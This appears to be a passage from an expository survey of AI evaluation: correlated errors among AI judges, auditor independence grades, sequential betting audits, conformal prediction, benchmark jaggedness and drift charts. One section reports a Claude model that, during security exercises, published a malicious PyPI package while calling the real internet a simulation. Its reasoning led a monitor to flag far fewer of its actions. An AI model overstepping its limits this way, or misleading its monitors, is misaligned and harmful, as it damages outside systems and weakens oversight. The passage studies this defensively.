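In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required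 the smallest circle that contains them. These circles are very different when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs voting. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 tests, and the worst trios also failed 419 times.

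### What correlated votes are worth

The correlation between two inspectors' misses, written ρ, measures how far they overlap. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both inspectors miss exactly the same errors. If inspector A misses a share p_A of errors and inspector B a share p_B, the share that both miss is

p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and each inspector misses 10% of them. If the two inspectors' misses are independent, the second catches nine of the 10 errors that the first missed, and only one gets past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. The second inspector still catches 90% of all errors, but only about half of the 10 that the first one missed.

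A similar calculation applies to larger panels. Score each inspector 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If n inspectors have the same miss rate p and are independent, the variance of their average score is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent inspectors:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

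If nine inspectors are equivalent to two independent ones, then 1 + 8ρ = 4.5, and the correlation ρ is about 0.44. As the number of inspectors n grows, the equivalent number of independent ones, n_eff, approaches 1/ρ. At this correlation, even a thousand inspectors are equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

| Correlation | Errors that two inspectors both miss, if each misses 10% | Independent inspectors that nine are worth |
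|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.5 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

Panels with the same correlation between pairs of inspectors can differ in how often three or more inspectors all miss the same error. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, compare two explanations for a case where each inspector misses 10% of errors and each pair jointly misses 5%. If a few errors are invisible to every inspector and the inspectors miss the others independently, three inspectors all miss 4.65% of errors and nine all miss 4.64%, so the extra six add almost nothing. If errors instead range smoothly from easy to hard, the figures are 3.2% for three inspectors and 0.9% for nine. To find out whether a larger panel is worth paying for, a buyer has to test at least three inspectors on the same known errors.

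### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of nine inspectors worth two comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study of language models as judges. The study tested two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of four collections.

In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "A man is performing" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on stage". In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two hypotheses. For these three datasets, 100 people had labelled each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as ground truth. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two replies to a request, and the dataset includes the correct choice.

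| Collection | Average correlation of errors | Independent judges that the nine are worth | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94% on MNLI. The actual panel reached 72%, about the same as its best member. But nobody can identify the best judge without a set of questions with known answers. Voting is still better than picking a judge at random, since the average judge scored about 67.5%.

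Agreement among the judges was weaker evidence than it looked. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. EMM had the same weakness, since its five submodels all agreed with the bleed detector's wrong answers.

Some of the "errors" on MNLI may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But ambiguity is not the main explanation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

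Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, the correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same company and averaged 0.39 between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. These results weaken the case for CrossAudit's different-vendor rule, although Kohli cautions that correlations may differ in tasks such as code review.

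*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Pairs of judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24. Using a different model therefore reduces the overlap but still leaves a good deal of it.

Measuring the overlap takes fairly little data. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions with known answers. Someone buying an inspector could run the same calculation on labelled cases from their own work, though they would need a larger sample if errors are rare.

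### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor can also depend on the audited system in ways unrelated to its model. The audited company may pay the auditor, or the system may supply all the records the auditor sees. Ghanem and Al-Bander's September 2026 protocol gives an audit three separate grades, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who runs the audit | What the auditor runs on | What the evidence can withstand |
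|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself or its operators | The same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | Nothing, because it is the system's own account |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Tampering by the system, because the provider keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | Another vendor's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Tampering by anyone after the event, because an outside witness can verify signed records |
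| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Invention of false records, because secure hardware proves which program produced them |

If a supplier won't disclose which model its system uses, the second grade can be at most 1. A named person has to sign the audit's conclusion, whatever the grades.

An auditor's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone seeking an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one of the protections. A captured auditor will approve anything, an honest auditor with the same blind spots as the system will miss what the system missed, and forged records can mislead even an honest and independent auditor. An auditor appointed by a regulator therefore gets an overall grade of 0 if it runs the audited system's own model and relies on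 that system's account of its actions.

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary AI agent that checks invoices. A company's internal audit team (grade 1) runs a second agent on the same model (grade 0) and reads the provider's logs (grade 1). Each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a common cause, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what it finds, the audit exposes 5.9% of the missed faults. It exposes no cases in which an operator rewrote the logs. An outside firm (grade 2) that used a different vendor's model with some fixed checks (grade 3) and tamper-evident records (grade 3) would expose at least 77% of each kind of fault considered.

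These figures come from assumptions, not measurements of a real audit. Under other assumptions that Ghanem and Al-Bander tried, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2% to 16%. The gap between the two audits remains large, but the exact percentages mean little.

Taking the lowest grade also has a drawback, because a 2 for who pays and a 2 for which model don't measure the same thing. In the same calculation, an internal team with a different model and the best evidence (1, 3 and 3) exposes at least 52% of every kind of fault. An audit with a 2 in every column exposes at least 46%, yet it gets the higher overall grade. Averaging would be worse, because a regulator's auditor with an independent model but only the provider's logs (3, 3 and 1) would average 2.3 and still expose none of the rewritten logs. The protocol therefore requires the auditor to publish all three grades, and readers should look at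 those first.

The argument for the lowest grade is strongest when somebody wants to cheat. A hospital that tests a scan reader for its own use has less reason to fear forged records. The second column will usually matter more to the hospital, because models can share errors even when nobody intends it.

### What happens when the inspector reads the model's reasoning

An inspector can also pick up the inspected model's mistake from the evidence when nobody has tampered with anything. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

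In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, although it had clear evidence that the internet was real.

Anthropic later tested whether one of its monitors would have caught this. The monitor uses another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to review records of a model's work for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and a second filter checks what it flags. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the records included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results. According to Anthropic, this was because the reasoning had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

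Since the monitor ran on the same model both times, the difference must have come from what it read. Another Anthropic experiment supports this. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident without the preceding record were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time. An inspector can therefore repeat a mistake because of the evidence it reads, even if it runs on a different model, and starting from the raw facts can help it avoid the mistake even if it runs on the same one.

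However, removing the reasoning is not always better. In another incident, an unreleased research model eventually realized that it was attacking a real system and wrote this in its reasoning. The monitor caught this, but probably only because of what the model had written there, since it flagged none of the messages, actions or results.

A sensible procedure would be to run the inspector twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person review cases where the verdicts differ. That would double the cost of monitoring and probably raise more false alarms. Anthropic's comparison can't be used to estimate how many more, because it covers three known incidents and no harmless work.

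### Simpler guards

All these inspectors are AI systems that nobody fully understands. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend relying on such systems as little as possible. In their field, assurance means having good reason to believe that a harmful failure will be very rare, perhaps no more than one in a million uses. They argue that testing alone can't establish this and that engineers also have to understand how the critical parts work. They consider that infeasible for today's AI, so they propose treating the AI as unreliable and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can build and verify by conventional methods.

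A guard for a self-driving car might calculate the stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres. If the nearest obstacle is closer than that distance plus a margin, the guard brakes, whatever the driving software recommends. An engineer can check this rule completely, and it shares no training data with the software.

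A simple guard will sometimes intervene needlessly. On a wet road the deceleration might be only 4 metres per second squared, and the car would need 50 metres to stop. A guard that can't tell whether the road is wet must assume it is, so on a dry road it brakes 25 metres too early. Knight and Leveson describe a similar trade-off on the Swedish railways, where two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. That works because a stopped train is safe, even if it is late. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so the Airbus A310 needed backup procedures for when its two flap-control programs disagreed.

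According to Shape of Code, N independent versions of a program cost around N times as much as one, though AI agents have made writing programs much cheaper. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate everything and that most would protect only their most critical functions. A simple guard for one function costs less than a second full system, but somebody still has to design, verify and maintain it.

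Perception is the harder problem, because the stopping rule depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a guard that has to tell a child from a plastic bag probably needs AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. For such guards they recommend diversity, several layers of defense and narrowly defined operating conditions, with simpler or different systems guarding them.

Diverse systems can still share errors, and a small correlation between their failures increases joint failures by a larger factor when failures are rare. Suppose a camera system and a laser system each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one in a million. With a correlation of only 0.1, both miss about one in 10,000, or 100 times as many. Thick fog could easily cause such a correlation, since it hides obstacles from both. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental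 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

Even a fixed check that uses no AI can share errors with the AI system it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that if the check reads its data through the same connection as the AI, it inherits any fault in that connection. The engineers who wrote the check and the people who set up the AI may also share a wrong idea of what the system should do.

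A simple limit works for a car's speed but not for medical advice, as with the Etzionis' Guardians. A few lines of code can reject an overdose but will accept a safe dose of the wrong drug, so a hospital that wants to automate the check for the right drug needs an AI inspector. The hospital should give the inspector the patient's records without the model's explanation, at least at first. It should also use cases with known answers to measure how many of the model's errors the inspector also makes.

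## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

The number of cases with known answers that a hospital needs depends on what it wants to claim about a model or an inspector. The easiest claim to test is that its failure rate is below a given level, and the easiest evidence to interpret is a run of tests with no failures.

### Three divided by n

If a model fails on a share p of cases, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. After n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. Supporting a claim that a model fails at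 most 1% of the time takes about 300 tests without a failure, and supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the 1% claim then needs about 475 tests. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard but has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests, so a buyer who required zero failures would usually reject it. Allowing up to 12 failures in 2,000 tests gives equally strong evidence for the 1% claim, and the same model would pass about 79% of the time.

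A reliability map contains a separate claim for each region. Claiming a failure rate below 1% in each of 20 regions takes about 6,000 clean tests. Spreading 300 tests evenly over those regions would leave 15 for each, and 15 clean tests only show that the failure rate is below 18%. Random sampling is also slow for rare regions. A tester would have to collect about 30,000 random cases to get 300 from a region that contains 1% of all cases, so it is better to look for such cases deliberately.

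Even 6,000 tests leave a good chance that some claim is wrong. If every region failed slightly more than 1% of the time, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one passed all 300 of its tests. Being 95% confident in all 20 claims at once takes about 600 tests per region, or 12,000 in total, with no failures.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the model will be used on. Testing on 300 slices from ten patients' scans gives much less evidence than testing on scans of 300 patients, because a model that misses a faint bleed in one slice will probably miss it in the next. Planted errors don't meet these assumptions either, as Dong's code audits showed.

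### An auditor that hunts for failures

Many people who test AI systems don't draw hundreds of random cases, because experts have to label them and that is expensive. They pick 10 to 50 cases that look difficult, choose each new one in light of the results so far, and stop when they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can prove. (This is Siyu Zhou, not the Lexin Zhou who worked on the 18 scales of difficulty.)

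Ordinary statistics are misleading when an auditor searches for failures, for two reasons. First, the sample contains too many hard cases, so its error rate overstates the model's. Second, an auditor who can stop at any time is more likely to wrongly reject a model. A p-value is the probability of results at least this bad if the model meets the standard, and auditors usually reject a model when it falls below 5%. If they recalculate it after every case and are willing to continue indefinitely, it will eventually fall below 5% even for a model that meets the standard.

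The paper replaces the question of average accuracy with one that a hunting auditor can answer. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all cases and on which the model's average score is below a threshold q. The experiments set ε at 5%. The audit then tests two opposed hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the search will settle on failing groups within a budget of m tests and keep choosing failing groups from then on.

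If the evidence goes against the model's hypothesis, the model has a failure mode, but evidence against the auditor's hypothesis means only that the model has passed this particular audit.

### Testing by betting

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the model will do badly. Before each test, the auditor chooses a group of inputs on which to bet against the model. After the test, the auditor multiplies the money by the probability of the result if the model's accuracy is some value below q, divided by the probability of the same result if the accuracy is exactly q.

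Suppose the phone company's standard for its billing assistant is 80% accuracy in every group, and the auditor bets that accuracy is only 50%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The auditor tries two simple questions, then moves to questions that need both arithmetic and a long document.

| Question | Kind | Answer | Auditor's money |
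|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | Right | $0.63 |
| 2 | Simple | Right | $0.39 |
| 3 | Arithmetic and document | Wrong | $0.98 |
| 4 | Arithmetic and document | Wrong | $2.44 |
| 5 | Arithmetic and document | Right | $1.53 |
| 6 | Arithmetic and document | Wrong | $3.81 |
| 7 | Arithmetic and document | Wrong | $9.54 |
| 8 | Arithmetic and document | Right | $5.96 |
| 9 | Arithmetic and document | Wrong | $14.90 |
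| 10 | Arithmetic and document | Wrong | $37.25 |

The auditor declares a failure mode once the money reaches $20, which happens here at the tenth question. If the model's accuracy in a group is exactly 80%, a bet multiplies the money by 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1 on average, and by less if the accuracy is higher. So if the model meets the standard in every group, the auditor can't make money on average, whichever groups it picks. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20, and so of wrongly declaring a failure mode, to 1 in 20, or 5%. The auditor can stop at any time without raising this limit.

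A fixed bet works badly when the failure is mild. If the model's accuracy in a group is 70%, the model falls short of the 80% standard, but an auditor who keeps betting on 50% will tend to lose money. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor adjust the bet to the failure rate seen so far. Even with a perfectly adjusted bet, mild failures take many more tests to expose than severe ones. Reaching $20 would take about 106 questions from that group on average, compared with about 13 if the accuracy were 50%.

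The auditor also loses money while searching. In the example, the two simple questions reduced the stake to 39 cents before the search reached the right group. Another version of the method divides the dollar among bets that start at different times. If the auditor had put half the dollar on a bet starting at question 1 and half on one starting at question 3, the total would have passed $20 at question 9.

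### What a pass certifies

The auditor's hypothesis is harder to reject, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find something. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid statistical test can do better than chance at rejecting it before the budget of m tests runs out. From then on, a second imaginary dollar grows with right answers. If the bet is on 95% accuracy against the 80% standard, each right answer multiplies the dollar by about 1.19 and each wrong one by 0.25, so 18 right answers in a row take it past $20. With a budget of 40, the model could pass at question 57 at the earliest.

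A pass shows only that this auditor's search had not settled on failing groups. Both hypotheses can be false, since a model may have a failure mode that the auditor never finds. The audit can then pass the model without any statistical error.

To certify that the model has no failure mode anywhere, the auditor must be what the paper calls asymptotically consistent, meaning that if a failing group exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on groups below the threshold. An auditor can do this by sampling at random and using the results to train a second model to predict where accuracy is low, as long as the second model becomes accurate with enough data. But the proof assumes a budget that grows without limit, so it doesn't show that 40 tests are enough. A company that reports a pass should also report the budget and how the auditor searched.

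When auditors write their own test questions, their conclusions apply only to that mix of questions, and a failing group they find may be rarer among real users than the 5% minimum.

### How few tests were enough

In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues made up a model's results on 448 difficult science questions. They set its accuracy at 85% or more in biology and physics and at various lower levels in chemistry, and used 85% as the threshold. The automated auditor couldn't see the subject labels. After every result, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict accuracy from the question's text. It then tested a question from the 5% with the lowest predicted accuracy. If those predictions were above the threshold, it instead explored questions it was less certain about.

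This auditor found the failures far more often than auditors whose sampling plans were fixed in advance. Combining adjusted bets with different starting times worked best. None of the methods flagged a failure mode when the simulated model had none.

The paper's headline claim is that as few as 20 observations can support a conclusion. An auditor that already knew where the failures were could finish in 15 to 25 tests, so reaching a conclusion in about 20 requires a large drop in accuracy and either good prior knowledge or an efficient search. Chemistry also made up 42% of the questions, so the failing group was much easier to find than one near the 5% minimum would have been.

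The auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a failure mode, and Zhou and colleagues warn that users could mistake these passes for evidence of reliability. Stronger auditors also took longer to pass a sound model because they kept choosing the groups where it did worst, so a quick pass can be a sign of a weak auditor.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system's output matched the experts' annotations 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Agreement was below the threshold of 83% in 11 categories. The auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to sample more often from those with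 low agreement, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

All the auditors in these experiments were programs. Zhou and colleagues leave to later work how well the method suits people, or people working with AI agents. The error guarantee holds however the auditor chooses cases, but that choice affects the chance of finding a failure.

### Conformal prediction

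An audit judges the model as a whole or on a group of inputs. Conformal prediction instead attaches a guarantee to the model's answers by replacing each one with a set of possible answers. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data.

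Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four labels for a chest X-ray: pneumonia, fluid, collapsed lung and normal. A hospital that wants the right label in the set 90% of the time would do the following:

1. Collect 99 calibration X-rays with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right label, so a high score means that the model did badly.
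3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.82.
4. For a new X-ray, list every label that would score 0.82 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 18%.

If the model gives a new X-ray 70% for pneumonia, 22% for fluid, 5% for a collapsed lung and 3% for normal, the set contains pneumonia and fluid. If it gives another X-ray 95% for normal, the set contains only that label.

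The guarantee assumes that the new X-ray comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. There is a 90% chance that the rank is 90 or lower, and in that case the set contains the right label. For n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the hospital uses the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The ranges for heart outlines use the same calculation.

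The assumption about the data is called exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration cases and the new case carries no information. Distribution shift violates this assumption, as it did in Salem and colleagues' experiment.

As with the heart outlines, the 90% is an average over all cases. If 80% of cases are ordinary and their sets contain the right label 96.25% of the time, the guarantee still holds when the sets for unusual cases contain it only 65% of the time. The same problem affects an inspector that accepts only X-rays with a single label in the set. If half of all sets have one label and the larger sets contain the right label 99% of the time, the single labels could be right only 81% of the time.

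No choice of score can turn the average guarantee into one for every possible input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts earlier work by Vovk, Lei and Wasserman showing that this is impossible for an arbitrary continuous distribution. With continuous features, the calibration data almost never contain an exact copy of the new case, and the other cases provide no information about it unless we assume something about how similar cases behave.

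The hospital can still calibrate separately for each region it defined in advance, if it has enough cases. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples, so with a particular sample the true share of sets that contain the right label may fall below 90%. That share has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90% with 99 calibration cases, and about one point with 999. A map of 20 regions, each with one-point precision, would take about 20,000 labelled cases.

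### Why losses in use can exceed benchmark losses

A tester who can't run that many cases might rely on a published benchmark. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans studies when relying on benchmarks misleads users. He calls a model "jagged" if it does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar.

In his mathematical model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at scattered known points and interpolates between them. The true answers follow a random path, so the AI's expected squared error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. For a task at distances a and b from the nearest known points on either side, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). Its average over a gap of length X is X/6.

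Long gaps contain more tasks than short ones, so users meet them more often. Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of two and eight meters. The average span is five meters, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In general, the user's average loss exceeds that of a benchmark with one task per gap by the factor

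1 + CV²

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 and the factor is 1.36. If the known points are scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and users experience twice the benchmark loss. Adding more random points reduces both losses but leaves the factor at 2.

That factor holds only for a benchmark that samples every gap equally. A benchmark that drew tasks in the same proportions as users do would have no such bias, and one made mostly of unusually hard tasks would overstate users' losses. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a version of the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans gives the general condition that losses in use exceed benchmark losses exactly when an organization's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

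Suppose a model gets 2% of letters and 20% of contracts wrong. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 11%. A law firm whose work is 80% contracts would have an error rate of 16.4%, while an office whose work is 80% letters would have one of 5.6%. Gans therefore wants suppliers to report performance by task category, so that each buyer can calculate an average weighted by its own mix of work. The buyer doesn't need to run new tests, but the supplier needs enough tests in every category.

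Gans's model also gives a rough idea of what a reliability map is worth. For a user who would only break even by relying on the AI for every task, because the losses from errors cancel the benefits, a perfect map showing which tasks to skip would be worth about a third as much as an AI that never made errors. If the known points were three times as dense, relying on the AI for everything would already be worth two thirds as much as an error-free AI, and the map would add only about one percentage point. Higher stakes make a map more valuable, so it is worth more to a hospital than to someone drafting a birthday speech with the same AI. These results are theoretical and have not been fitted to data from real users.

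### How fast users can learn a map

In practice, users have to build the map from test results. Gans models them as assuming that similar tasks have similar reliability, and as always testing next where they are least certain. After an initial period of t₀ tests, the variance of their estimate at the least-known task is at most

4σ²γ_t / (t − t₀)

where t is the number of tests so far, σ² is the noise in a single test result and γ_t is the most information that t tests could provide about the map. If a few tests reveal nearly everything, γ_t grows slowly and the variance shrinks quickly. If every region has to be learned separately, γ_t keeps growing and learning is slow.

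How fast γ_t grows depends on how many features affect reliability and how abruptly reliability changes between similar tasks. Ignoring small correction factors, Gans's formulas imply that halving the limit on the variance requires the following increases in testing.

| Features that affect reliability | If reliability changes abruptly | If it changes smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many tests | 2.3 times |
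| 3 | 16 times | 3 times |
| 10 | About 2,000 times | 8 times |

A company that uses a model for one kind of form with a fixed template can therefore learn where it works fairly quickly, but someone who uses a model for open-ended questions may never finish testing it. The formula gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so it proves that this many tests are enough but doesn't prove that fewer would fail, although Gans calls the result a speed limit.

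Cautious users who test only the tasks they already trust to the AI will also never find out that an update has improved it on other tasks. For instance, a hospital that sends every unusual scan to a doctor might not notice that a new version reads those scans correctly 97% of the time instead of 66%. The hospital should keep running the model on a sample of those scans and compare its answers with the doctor's findings, without using the model's answers for treatment. Gans assumes that updates never make the AI worse at any task, but real updates can, so the hospital also needs to keep testing the scans it already trusts the model to read.

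### When the map goes out of date

Patients, scanners and software change, so a map built last year may no longer be right. Factories have long used control charts to detect changes in their processes. The simplest chart plots a measurement at regular intervals and raises an alarm when it leaves a set range. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI deteriorates, describes CUSUM as effective at catching subtle, gradual changes.

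Suppose the hospital checks 100 random accepted predictions every week and normally finds four errors. Each week it adds the number of errors minus five to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds eight.

| Week | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 |
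| 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

The alarm comes in week 9. A simple chart with its limit three standard deviations above the mean would need ten errors in one week to raise an alarm, so it would have raised none. CUSUM usually detects a small lasting change sooner, while the simple chart works well for a sudden large one. If the error rate rose in week 4, the hospital had to check 600 predictions after the change to detect it. A lower limit would have given an earlier warning but more false alarms.

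Checking 600 predictions takes a lot of expert time, so some monitors track changes in the inputs instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a preprint mostly by FDA researchers, uses control charts to detect unfamiliar inputs and data drift. The 2025 review also cites a study that used CUSUM to track how much COVID-19 audio recordings differed from earlier ones.

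*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) warns that large samples can make inconsequential shifts look important on an input chart. With a million patients in each of two years, a difference of a tenth of a year in average age would be statistically significant but would hardly affect a scan reader. The chart should ignore changes too small to matter, and only labelled cases can show which changes matter. The paper also cautions against using radiologists' reports as a substitute for the scans, because new staff or a new template can change the reports even when the scans stay the same.

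The inspector can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI judges that check other medical AI, such as a program that writes up doctors' consultations. Doctors who audit a random sample might find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same. The paper proposes a CUSUM chart of how often doctors disagree with the judge. It also proposes a sequential probability ratio test, which multiplies likelihood ratios as the betting auditor does. Statisticians have applied that test in hindsight to death records from the Bristol heart surgery scandal and from the practice of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of his patients.

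For AI judges, this is still a proposal. Drift monitors are also hard to test realistically, because few hospitals have records of a real change with the right answers from before and after it. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* gives this as a reason for the limited scope of its tests. Researchers can simulate a change by adding unusual scans to ordinary ones, but an abrupt simulated change may be easier to detect than a gradual real one.

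An alarm doesn't identify the cause. More disagreement between doctors and the judge could come from a change in the judge, the program it checks or the patients, so the 2026 paper recommends reviewing all three. It also warns against simply switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs, since that may remove a safeguard. The hospital should first check that its fallback works. If the fallback is a doctor reading every case, the hospital needs to confirm that enough doctors are available.
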